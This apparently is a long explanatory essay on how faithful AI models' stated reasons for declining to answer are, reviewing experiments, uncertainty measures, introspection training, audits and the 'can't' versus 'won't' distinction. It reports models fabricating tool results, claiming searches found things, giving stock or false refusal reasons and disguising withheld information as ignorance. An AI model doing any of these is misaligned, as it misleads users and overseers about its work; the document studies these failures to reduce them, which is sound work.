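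Accepting the AI's advice more often was good in this experiment because the AI never gave bad advice. Experts whose AI had sometimes declined ended with a good option in 87% of the last two decisions, compared with 78% for experts in the control group, though they had started with slightly better choices. For everyone else, the figures were 85% and 90%. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored perfectly, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could lead to more mistakes.

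Wording can also affect how much people rely on answers the model does give. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been chance. Since the first-person phrases worked better, a reason about the model might make people more careful than one about the question, but the experiment did not test refusals.

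Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people could better tell which answers were right. Both studies used older models, but they mainly concern how people read, which has probably changed less than the models.

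A refusal also keeps users from relying on an invented answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI-generated persona that made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering. Users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. People may prefer a false answer to a refusal and still be worse off with it.

### Faithful and unfaithful reasons for the same refusal

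None of these studies compared how faithful and unfaithful reasons for the same refusals affect reliance. The researchers wrote the reasons and assigned the refusals by design, so there was no faithful version to compare. The results show that reasons can affect people without being faithful, but not whether faithfulness changes what people do next.

A simple example with invented figures shows how satisfaction could hide such a difference. Suppose a model declines 100 questions. In half of these cases it lacks a document, and in the other half it would have answered if the prompt had not offered "unknown". Supplying the document fixes the first kind of refusal, and removing the option fixes the second. A user who reads a reason takes the step it suggests, and a user who reads a bare refusal picks one of the two steps at random:

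| What the model gives as its reason | Refusals that the user's next step fixes |
|---|---|
| The actual cause each time | 100 |
| "I couldn't find enough information" each time | 50 |
| Nothing | About 50 |

The stock reason helps no more than a bare refusal. But if people respond as they did to the scripted refusals, they will like it better than a bare refusal, and they may like it as much as the faithful reason. In that case, a developer who measured only satisfaction could not tell the stock reason from the faithful one.

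To run the comparison with real people, researchers would need refusals whose causes they already knew. Each participant would read the same refusal with its actual cause, a different but plausible reason, or no reason. The two reasons should be similar in length and tone, since length alone can make people more confident. The researchers would record what each participant did next, how long it took and whether they got the right answer.

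Researchers could adapt the two measures of reliance to reasons for not knowing. Over-reliance would be the share of misleading reasons that people act on, and under-reliance would be the share of useful reasons that they ignore.

Such a study would also need to separate faithfulness from accuracy, since an accurate but unfaithful reason could be as useful to some users as a faithful one. Faithfulness should matter most when the user wants to change the model's behaviour, because editing the prompt works only if the edit removes a cause of that behaviour.

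To learn that a reason is empty, participants would have to see the consequences of acting on it, preferably many times. Neither of the 2026 experiments on refusals gave people this feedback, so nobody could learn this during the session. With practice, users might learn to ignore a stock phrase that never helps them. They might learn slowly, though, given the students who kept trusting a flawed aid after watching it fail.

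## Ways to make stated reasons more faithful

The safest way to get a faithful reason is to rely as little as possible on the model's reports about itself. Sometimes a developer can take the reason from a record of what happened, or find it by testing the model from outside. Otherwise the model has to supply the reason, and training may make it better at this.

### Reasons taken from a record

When a model searches the web or queries a database, the program that runs the model can log the request and the result. If the search returned nothing, the program can add that fact to the refusal, so the model does not have to work out why it declined.

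Models do not always report tool failures correctly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made the tool fail every time. If the tool returned an unreadable value and the model said it could not access balances, that reason was false, because the tool was there to look them up. With a short business-style prompt, 14.1% of 688 replies were dishonest, meaning that they gave a false reason or presented a value the tool had not supplied. Nearly all of them presented such a value, and the published rates imply only one refusal with a false reason, compared with about 12 when the prompt did not mention tool results.

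The rate of dishonest replies depended most on whether the tool reported its own failure. None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering. This reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%, and the model's status line was right more than 99% of the time. A program can read that line and supply the reason for the refusal.

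Search tools are harder to handle because they usually return their best matches even when none contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions and deleted every passage that could answer them from the search index. They then compared an ordinary search tool with one that returned a short message saying it had found no reliable results:

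| Model | Declined, ordinary tool | Declined, tool that reports a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 (average) | 24.4% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (average) | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Under 1% |

This is an intervention test of the reason "my search found nothing". The reason would usually be faithful for the models in the first row, because the search result changed their abstention rate by 59 percentage points. It would rarely be faithful for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, because they mostly answered from memory, and were right 39% of the time. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, often wrote that it had found something when the tool had returned only refusals.

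The stated reason can also be incomplete. On one of the two question sets, Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 34% of the time when the message only reported the miss, and 70% of the time when the message also suggested searching again or answering "unknown". The suggestion helped cause many of the refusals that followed it.

The tool's message can also be wrong, because outside an experiment something has to judge whether the search failed. A strict AI judge caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions but also rejected the results for 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. If the model declines one of those answerable questions because "the search found nothing", its stated reason is faithful but inaccurate.

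Developers can at least stop a model from claiming a search it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the program that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model cannot see. If a reply cites a search without a valid receipt, the model must have made the search up. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a genuine receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim, so their receipts also record the exact claim, the passage that supports it and the steps that produced it.

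None of this proves that the search result caused the refusal. The model might have declined anyway because the prompt offered "unknown". A developer can ensure that an empty search causes the refusal by having the program, rather than the model, decline whenever the search finds nothing.

### Measuring the source of uncertainty from outside

If the model used no tools, there is no event to look up. A developer can instead change one thing at a time and see what makes the answers vary. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, do this in three ways. They put five paraphrases of a question to one model, put the original question to five copies of the model with slightly different extra training, and put it to one model five times with some randomness in its choice of words. Each time, they group the answers that mean the same thing and calculate the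 entropy of the groups:

uncertainty = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if all five answers agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Taparia and colleagues also give more weight to answers that the model assigns a higher probability.

Suppose a developer makes a model give a year for the bridge every time, and gets these invented answers:

| What varies | Answers | Uncertainty |
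|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 1887, 1887, 1887, 1887, 1887 | 0 |
| Copy of the model | 1887, 1891, 1902, 1879, 1887 | 1.33 |
| Random choice of words | 1887, 1887, 1887, 1887, 1891 | 0.50 |

Rewording the question has no effect, but small changes to the model have a large effect. This suggests that the model has no firm knowledge of the bridge, so "I don't have reliable information about this bridge" would be a better reason than "your question is ambiguous".

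The knowledge measure has the weakest support. Taparia and colleagues tested how well each measure could tell wrong answers from right ones on trivia questions, using a score where guessing gets 0.5. Varying the wording scored 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B. Varying the model scored 0.50 for both. Copies of the same model probably share most of its gaps, so they can give the same wrong answer. None of the three measures worked well on school maths problems.

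The wording measure may not detect ambiguity either. Every faithful paraphrase of "How far is it to Springfield?" leaves out the state, so a model that always gives the distance to Springfield, Illinois, will answer all of them the same way. The measures also overlap, since an ambiguous question can make the randomly sampled answers vary, so a developer cannot treat them as separate shares of a total, one for each cause.

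The content of the answers can be more informative than how much they vary. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collect ten of a model's answers to a question and have a second model explain why they differ. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The first model knew the facts, but its answers differed because 1920 included part of both men's terms.

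To check these diagnoses, the researchers clarified the questions and measured how much the uncertainty fell. For Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, it fell by 37.1% when the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24.3% when it was a gap in knowledge. The larger drop for ambiguity is what a correct diagnosis would predict, but uncertainty also fell considerably on questions that were supposedly clear. For GPT-3.5 on another set, the figures were 27.7% and 23.7%, so the diagnosis made little difference.

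They also had the second model name the missing knowledge, then added a short explanation of it from the web. On physics questions that GPT-4o was unsure about, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. This result is useful even if the diagnosis was not exactly right. Showing that the diagnosis was right would also require adding an explanation of another concept from the same field and checking whether it helped less.

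An ordinary confidence score cannot replace these methods. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three closely matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one leaves out a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty, and all 16 were worse at picking out bad answers when the test went beyond single-answer questions. Asking the model how confident it was worked well on single-answer questions, but its score fell by more than half on questions with several acceptable answers.

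All these methods explain why a model's answers vary, which may not be why it declined. The model in the bridge example could have shaky knowledge and still have chosen "unknown" only because the prompt offered that option. As with tools, the measurement becomes a faithful reason if it controls the refusal. For example, a program could decline whenever the answers vary too much with the wording and tell the user "my answer depends on how I read your question". The drawback is that the model has to answer every question many times.

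### Training models to name the right source

An option that takes less computation is to train the model to give the right kind of reason in its first reply. In 2024, Deng, Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite answerable questions into unanswerable ones of several kinds, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. They then trained the model on replies that declined to answer and explained the problem. The same year, Xu and colleagues introduced SaySelf, which samples many answers from a model and has GPT-4 summarise how they disagree. The model then learns to write such a summary about itself, along with a confidence score. Unlike Deng and colleagues' explanations, which describe a flaw in the question, SaySelf's are based on the model's own behaviour, although GPT-4's interpretation of the disagreements is a guess.

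Ren and colleagues, who built UA-Bench, used rewards instead of model replies. They started with maths problems and made two kinds of variant, some with a condition missing and others rewritten to be too hard for the model. The model had the same three choices as in UA-Bench, and the rewards were:

- +1 for a right answer, or for the right reason on a variant
- 0 for citing its own limits on an ordinary problem
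- −1 for anything else

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so on an ordinary problem the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% and otherwise admit its limits. The model also loses a point for saying that a sound problem is flawed, which discourages the mistake that models made most often on factual questions.

The researchers trained two small models on 5,000 problems. For one of them, they also trained a copy with ordinary rewards on answerable problems only. These are the UA-Bench scores:

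| Model | Knowledge: question at fault | Knowledge: own limits | Reasoning: question at fault | Reasoning: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 67.6 | 7.6 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary rewards | 69.6 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewards for reasons | 69.0 | 20.7 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, before | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, rewards for reasons | 71.2 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 60.8 |

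Both models became much better at admitting their limits, and their accuracy rose slightly. The training used only maths, but the improvement carried over to factual questions. With ordinary rewards, the smaller model became worse at giving reasons and almost stopped recognising flawed maths problems. The scores for admitting limits are still below 67, the score a model would get by citing its limits every time.

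After training, the model that had claimed the chess problem had no closed form said instead that it could not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues describe this as more faithful reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the stated reason matches how they made the problem. A model could decline because a problem looks long and unfamiliar, then notice the missing condition and cite that. It would get the full reward for a reason that is true of the problem but did not cause the refusal.

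Their data could be used to test faithfulness, because each problem with a missing condition comes from a complete one. If the model declines the incomplete version and solves the complete one, the missing condition probably made the difference. If it declines both, its stated reason, that the problem leaves out a condition, was not the whole cause.

### Training models to report their own workings

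Another approach takes the training examples from experiments on the model itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They trained a copy of the model to predict these results:

| Model making the prediction | Fully correct predictions |
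|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 83.4% |

The trained Qwen model did much better than another model with the same kind of training, which suggests that it used some privileged access. A developer could train a model to predict what it would do if the "unknown" option were removed, the records agreed or a missing document were added, so the same method could work for refusals. But training changes the model, and Li and colleagues' copy learned to explain the original Qwen3-8B, so its explanations may not fully apply to the copy.

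Even perfect training examples don't guarantee that a model uses its internal state when it reports on it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report simple internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron, one of a network's small units. After ordinary training on correct values, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, many reports did not change to match, especially for neurons in the later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other information that usually went with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

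They largely fixed it by also replacing the value at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new one. The model could no longer infer the answer from the surrounding text, so it had to use the neuron. This also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English. However, the ability did not transfer to neurons or layers not included in training. A refusal may depend on thousands of such values, so this method is still far from producing reports like "I declined because I didn't recognise the bridge".

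The same shortcut could affect reasons for refusing. A model that learns to say "I don't recognise this name" might say it because the name looks obscure, even when its recognition features had no effect on the refusal. The reports would seem accurate unless someone tested them by changing those features directly.

Two other projects train models to report on themselves. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) teaches small models to identify the sentence in a prompt whose internal processing researchers have disturbed, using examples from each model's own runs. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to describe behaviours they learned in earlier training. The second method could be useful for refusals caused by a training penalty, since models in *Honesty over Accuracy* never gave their learned caution as a reason. But the paper on adapters does not test whether the descriptions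 come from introspection in the strict sense.

A second system can also read the model's internal states, so that the developer does not have to trust the model's own report. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's activations into related words as the model writes its reasoning. A simple classifier then judges from changes in these words whether the reasoning is faithful. Across five sets of questions, the classifier was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For one of the two models tested, an AI judge that read only the written reasoning averaged about 58%.

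That may be good enough to flag suspicious explanations for review, but it is not enough to certify that a particular explanation is faithful. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so it could rely on features that merely accompany unfaithful reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not test it on refusals.

### What the reward has to measure

Training makes a model better at whatever earns the reward, and most rewards for explanations do not depend on what caused the model's behaviour. Suppose the records about the bridge do conflict, but the model declined because the prompt offered "unknown". Three kinds of reward would treat its explanation differently:

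| What the reward measures | "The records conflict" | "You offered 'unknown' as an option" |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing people find the reason | High | Probably low |
| Whether the reason matches the known flaw in the question | High | Low |
| Whether removing the factor changes the refusal | Low | High |

A model learns to give faithful reasons only if the reward depends on the actual cause. Rewarding convincing reasons trains it to sound plausible, and rewarding correct labels trains it to be accurate, but in this example both rewards teach it to give the wrong reason.

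Cheah and colleagues built a reward of this kind for ordinary answers. They inserted a word or a hint into a question, checked whether it changed the model's decision, and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the decision. They balanced the cases where the insertion changed the decision with those where it didn't, so a model that always mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

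For inserted words, the correlation between how much a word influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. The reported scores for hints about someone's opinion are higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but they match the scores on a separate prediction task to three decimal places, so one set may be a mistake.

A model can learn to detect what caused its decision and still leave it out of its explanation, so it has to practise giving explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the model on that prediction task, answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. These copies became fairly good at it, but when asked to explain a decision, they still often wrote that the word had no effect.

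The main weakness of this training is that it covers only the causes researchers think to insert. After training on random words, Llama became slightly better at admitting the influence of someone's opinion (0.18), but Qwen did not. A model trained to mention the "unknown" option might still fail to mention a cautious instruction elsewhere in the prompt.

This kind of training also needs more computation, because someone has to find out what changes each decision, and the results apply only to that model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a substitute that needs less computation. It identifies an influential word in the input and builds an example explanation around it, which the researchers call "pseudo-faithful" because there is no truly faithful explanation to copy.

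The causes can also change during training. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered at the start and did not update those labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions moving closer to the old labels. A little of this could help with refusals. If a model learned to decline because of conflicting records only when those records really stopped it from answering, its reasons would become more faithful and its refusals easier to predict. Li and colleagues suggest deliberately training a model's behaviour to match its explanations.

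### An audit of stated reasons

A developer can test a model's reasons without access to its internal states. The audit applies the intervention test to a large number of real refusals:

1. Collect refusals from ordinary use, run each question several times, and keep those the model usually declines.
2. Sort them by stated reason. Another model can do this if people check a sample.
3. Remove the factor that the model cited. Make the records agree, add the missing detail, supply the document or connect the tool.
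4. Make a control edit to another copy of the same prompt. It should be about as long and in the same place, but leave the cited factor alone.
5. Count how many refusals turn into answers after each edit. Wrong answers count too, because the audit tests what made the model decline.
6. Make the same edits to similar prompts where the model declined but gave a different reason.

The matched questions from Goloburda and colleagues are a good model for the edits. People checked each version and rejected or rewrote any that did not isolate the intended source of uncertainty.

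With 200 refusals for each reason, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stated reason | Answered after removing the factor | Answered after the control edit | Answered after the same removal, where the model gave another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The records conflict" | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| "The question is ambiguous" | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| "I couldn't find enough information" | 70% | 10% | 68% |

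The stated reason "the records conflict" fails the audit. Making the records agree increased the share of refusals that became answers by only 3 percentage points more than the control edit did, with a standard error of about 3 points. The reason "the question is ambiguous" does fairly well. About 45% of those refusals seem to have depended on the ambiguity, and clarifying the question helped much less when the model had given another reason.

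The third reason would pass only if the developer looked at just the first two columns, because supplying a document led to an answer just as often when the model had cited something else. Missing information caused most refusals in this example, so the model's stock phrase was often right by luck, but it did not help to identify which refusals had that cause.

The developer should also test causes that no refusal mentions, such as the "unknown" option or an instruction to be careful. If removing one of these turns half the refusals in every group into answers, all the stated reasons are incomplete.

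Claims about the model's own limits are harder to audit. To test the claim "this is too hard for me", the developer could give the model the first steps of a solution and compare the result with the result of giving it equally long but useless steps. This audit cannot test the effect of a training penalty, because that would require a retrained copy of the model.

Audit results apply only to the model and prompt tested, so a developer who switches models has to repeat the audit. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, with the same tool and message, "my search found nothing" would often have been a faithful reason from Claude Haiku 4.5 but seldom from Opus 5.5.

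## The case for and against giving a reason

A user whose question goes unanswered still has to decide what to do next. The main argument for giving a reason is that it helps with this decision:

1. Different causes of ignorance call for different next steps.
2. The model can name the cause more reliably than the user can guess it.
3. So the model should name the cause when it declines.

Different causes mostly call for different steps. An ambiguous question needs rephrasing, a missing fact needs a search, and a problem that is too hard may need an expert. If nobody knows the answer, the user should give up. But some causes lead to the same step. Someone who wants to know when the bridge was built will probably go to the county archive whether the model doesn't recognise the bridge or has conflicting sources, so knowing which cause applies helps them little.

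Whether the model can explain why it doesn't know better than the user could guess depends on who has the relevant information. Users know what they meant, so they can often spot an ambiguity by rereading their own question. But the model may have received text that the user can't see, or lost text that the user assumes it still has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, notes that users may not know about the developer's instructions. It adds that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Suppose a user asks what budget they mentioned an hour ago, and that message is gone. If the model answers "I can't see the start of this conversation", the user knows to repeat the figure, whereas "I don't know" might make them think they never gave one.

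Asking for reasons also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. When Ren and colleagues made models attribute each refusal either to the question or to their own limits, the models were about as accurate as when they could simply write "I don't know".

This argument supports accurate reasons more strongly than faithful ones, which matter mainly to users who want to get this model to answer.

### How often a reason has to be right

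An example with invented figures shows how good the model's diagnosis must be. Suppose a model declines 100 questions, 60 because it lacks knowledge and 40 because the question is ambiguous. Searching elsewhere fixes the first kind and rephrasing fixes the second. A user who gets no reasons but has learned the usual mix should always search, and will be right 60 times. Reasons help only if following them makes the user right more often than that:

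| What the model does | Correct next steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gives no reasons, and the user always searches | 60 |
| Always blames the question | 40 |
| Blames the question 30 times and is right 20 times | 70 |
| Blames the question 30 times and is right 12 times | 54 |

If the user believes it, a model that always gives the question as the problem is worse than one that gives no reason. When the model writes that it lacks the information, the user does what they would have done anyway. The last two rows show that a reason changes the user's next step only when the model writes that the question is the problem, so that diagnosis has to be right more than half the time for the reason to help.

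Some models probably manage this. Claude Sonnet 4's UA-Bench scores on factual questions imply a lower limit on how often it is right when it blames the question. If it faced 40 flawed questions and 60 sound ones that it failed, it would be right at least 54% of the time. That limit assumes the worst case, in which it blames the question for every failure it does not attribute to its own limits. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 46% for Gemini 3 Flash, so its reasons might do harm. The comparison is rough because many of the flawed questions in UA-Bench would have no answer even if the user reworded them.

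The calculation changes if one mistake costs more than another. Suppose rephrasing takes one minute and searching takes ten, and a user whose first step fails tries the other. Without reasons, the user should now rephrase first every time. This wastes one minute in each of the 60 cases where the model lacked knowledge, or 60 minutes in all. Searching first would waste ten minutes in each of the 40 ambiguous cases, or 400 minutes. In general, a user should follow a reason only if

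chance that the reason is right > W / (W + M)

where W is the cost of following the reason when it is wrong, and M is the cost of ignoring it when it is right. The rule has the same form as the one for when a model should guess, with W in place of the penalty for a wrong answer. If an answer is worth an hour of the user's time, the thresholds are:

| Stated reason and next step | W | M | Has to be right more than |
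|---|---|---|---|
| "Your question is ambiguous" (rephrase) | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 9% |
| "I lack the information" (search) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 91% |
| "Nobody knows" (give up) | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 86% |

The model that gave 70 correct next steps now does more harm than good. It wrongly identifies the question as the problem 10 times, which wastes 10 minutes, and its own lack of information 20 times, which wastes 200. A user who ignored it and always rephrased first would lose only 60 minutes. The model that always identifies the question as the problem is now harmless, because its next step is the one the user would have taken anyway.

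An AI needs strong evidence before it says "nobody knows", because a user who believes it stops looking. If the AI is wrong when it gives any of the other reasons, the user may take a wrong first step but can still try another.

Few users could estimate these costs or the mix of causes, and a user who would otherwise pick a step at random would gain even from much less reliable reasons. But a developer can audit refusals to find how often each reason is right, then stop the model from giving reasons that fall below the threshold.

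### The argument against giving a reason

The opposing argument is about honesty rather than usefulness:

1. A reason for one's own conduct is a claim about what caused it.
2. Nobody should assert what they lack grounds for.
3. Models often lack grounds for claims about what caused their refusals.
4. So models often should not give reasons for their refusals.

A reason can be a justification rather than a causal claim. A doctor who declines to name a disease out of habit can still be justified because a test result is missing. "The records conflict" can likewise mean that declining is sensible given the evidence, whatever caused the AI to decline. Sarkar points out that effective explanations between people often justify an action, contrast it with an alternative, or describe what would have changed it. He thinks none of these has anything to do with causal mechanisms. That seems right for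 justifications, but a statement about what would have changed the action, such as "I would have given a year if the records had agreed", is a causal claim of the kind the intervention test checks, and in the bridge example it is false.

A model can therefore avoid making claims about what caused its response, but only with careful wording. The word "because" suggests a cause, and even without it, many readers will assume that a sentence following a refusal explains what caused the refusal.

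Philosophers disagree about how strong the grounds for an assertion must be. A strict view holds that people should assert only what they know. On this view, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets should not say before the draw that it will lose, but may say that it will almost certainly lose. A more lenient view requires only a reasonable belief. A model that cites conflicting records whenever it declines a question about local history fails both standards, because it would give the same reason whatever the cause of its ignorance.

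Users read a model's text as an assertion and act on it, even though one might object that a model only produces text and asserts nothing. The developer who trained the model to produce that text knows that users will do this.

Sarkar makes an especially strong version of the claim that models lack grounds, arguing that if a model has no information about how it produced an output, its explanation cannot reflect that process. The conclusion follows, but the premise is doubtful, since the concept injection experiments suggest that models have some access to their earlier states. Models may therefore have more information about some causes of their outputs than about others. The explanation "I don't recognise this name" has some support, but a model has no obvious way to detect the training penalty that made it cautious.

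Even so, an unsupported self-report can do harm. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT said that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it. The lawyer could have searched those databases, but the reply made this seem unnecessary. A false reason for a refusal is usually less dangerous because it doesn't support an invented answer, but "no record of the work survives" could also lead someone to stop searching.

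### Replies to the argument against

One reply is that people also confabulate, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice between identical stockings, yet nobody concludes that people should stop giving reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who holds models to a stricter standard than people in ordinary conversation.

This argument is less convincing when a lot depends on the cause, because then we don't simply take people's word either. An air accident investigator interviews the pilot but also checks the flight recorder. People also learn over time which of their friends and colleagues explain themselves well, and one person's bad excuse reaches only a few others. A popular model can give the same wrong reason to millions of users, most of whom will never find out it was wrong.

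Another reply is that a model can offer its reason as a guess, such as "I may be declining because I don't recognise this bridge". A guess needs weaker grounds than a firm claim. It also shows the user that the reason is a hypothesis, which they could test by supplying some background on the bridge and asking again.

A model's guess about why it doesn't know something can be honest but useless if it gives the same guess with every refusal. To be useful, the guess has to vary with the cause and be right often enough to justify acting on it. Its wording should also be as confident as the evidence supports. If an audit finds that unfamiliarity caused 70% of similar refusals, the model can fairly say "probably".

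The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The practical argument supports telling the user whatever helps them choose a next step, and the argument from honesty rules out unsupported claims about what caused the refusal. A reply can satisfy both if it describes the obstacle without presenting it as the cause of the refusal.

### Five policies for the bridge question

We can use the bridge example to compare five policies. As before, the user has pasted in both records and offered "unknown" as an option, and the model declines to answer mainly because it has that option.

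| Policy | What the model might write | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | "I can't give a year." | Nothing more |
| A reason about the question only | "The plaque gives 1887 and the parish history gives 1891." | The two records |
| A reason about the model, marked as a guess | "I may be declining because I know little about this bridge." | Evidence that this is often the cause |
| A reason only where someone has checked it | "Without the 'unknown' option, I usually give a year." | Repeated runs with and without the option |
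| No reason, but a next step | "The county archive may have the builder's accounts." | Some idea of where the answer might be |

**A bare refusal** avoids giving a false reason, and it is the right choice when every reason the model could give falls below the threshold. It also suits a program that will try the next source regardless of the reason. People's preference for explained refusals is a weak argument for giving them a reason that would mislead them.

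**A reason about the question only** works well here because the user can check both dates, though they may still assume that the conflict made the model decline. The policy also fails when nothing is wrong with the question. If the user had pasted in no records and asked when the county rebuilt the bridge, the model would have to give no reason or invent a flaw in the question.

**A reason about the model, marked as a guess,** works much better in the second case, where the prompt contains no records. Unfamiliarity is then a likely cause, and the user can respond to the guess by searching. If the prompt contained both records, the same guess would be wrong. The user might spend an hour collecting information about the bridge, and the model would still choose "unknown". A developer could allow such guesses only for questions the model must answer from memory.

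**A reason only where someone has checked it** is the only one of the five policies that would reveal the effect of the "unknown" option. If removing the option cut the refusal rate from 80% to 20%, ten runs with it and ten without would be convincing, because the 60-point difference would have a standard error of about 18 points. But that is still 20 runs for one question about a bridge, and somebody has to think of removing the option. Developers could instead test common kinds of prompt in advance and give the reason only for prompts that closely match them.

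**Suggesting a next step without giving a reason** can help even if nobody knows why the model declined to answer. The developer can also have the model suggest quicker steps first, such as a one-minute rephrasing before a ten-minute search. But the advice still implies a reason, since sending someone to an archive suggests that an answer exists. And if the archive is closed, a user who doesn't know that the records conflict can't tell what other evidence would settle the question.

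The best reply to this user gives the facts about the question and a next step: "These two records don't settle the year. The plaque gives 1887 and the parish history gives 1891. The builder's accounts in the county archive might show which is right." A user who wants to know why the model chose "unknown" would also need the checked reason.

### When "I can't" means "I won't"

Suppose someone asks a phone company's chatbot when the next phone goes on sale. The chatbot's instructions include the date and an order to keep it secret, and it replies "I don't have that information". This is an epistemic refusal, but its actual cause is the order to keep the date secret. Unlike a confabulated reason, the claim contradicts information in the chatbot's instructions.

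"I can't tell you that" is less clearly false, because people also use "can't" when they lack permission, as when a lawyer says she can't discuss a client's affairs. But many users who ask a question of fact will understand it as "I don't know". They may then search for a release date the company has not published, or rephrase the question several times. "I'm not allowed to discuss release dates" would save them the trouble.

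Disguising a refusal as ignorance also makes real statements of ignorance less useful. If "I don't know" sometimes means "I won't say", a user can't tell whether to look elsewhere or find someone with the authority to answer.

The best argument for disguising a secret as ignorance is that admitting to the secret can reveal part of it. "I'm not allowed to say when the new phone goes on sale" confirms that there is a new phone. Governments deal with this problem by neither confirming nor denying that they hold certain information. A chatbot could similarly reply, "I don't discuss unreleased products, whether or not there are any." This is true and reveals nothing, as long as the chatbot gives the same reply when there is no secret.

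Researchers can detect this kind of disguise by changing the rule and the knowledge separately. They first remove the order to keep the date secret but leave the date in the instructions. If the chatbot then gives the date, it did not withhold it earlier out of ignorance. Next, they remove the date and restore the order. If the chatbot still replies "I don't have that information", it gives the same reply with or without the date, so users cannot tell from the reply whether it has the date.

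The distinction between "can't" and "won't" also applies when a model declines to answer because it is unsure. If a model could answer the bridge question with 1887 and have a 60% chance of being right, but writes "I can't give a year", it is withholding a guess. The models trained with high penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy* are an extreme case of this. "I have a guess, but I'm not confident enough to recommend it" would be more accurate than "I can't", and would let the user ask for the guess anyway.

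A 60% guess may be enough for a user who only wants to know roughly how old the bridge is, but it won't be enough for one who is engraving the date on a new plaque. The conversation often doesn't show which kind of user is asking, which is a good reason for the model to mention that a guess is available.

### What developers' written rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, quotes two passages that bear on refusals. Under the first, Claude does not have to share its reasons for declining if it thinks this prudent, but it "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". Under the second, when Claude does help, it should either do its best or make clear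 where it falls short, and it should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do.

These rules allow Claude to refuse without giving a reason. They count against using "I don't know" to hide "I won't", because a user who believed it would not realise that Claude was declining to help. But the rules are about candour, which does not ensure that a reason is faithful. If Claude did not know that the "unknown" option had made it decline, it could follow both rules and still write that it declined because the records conflict.

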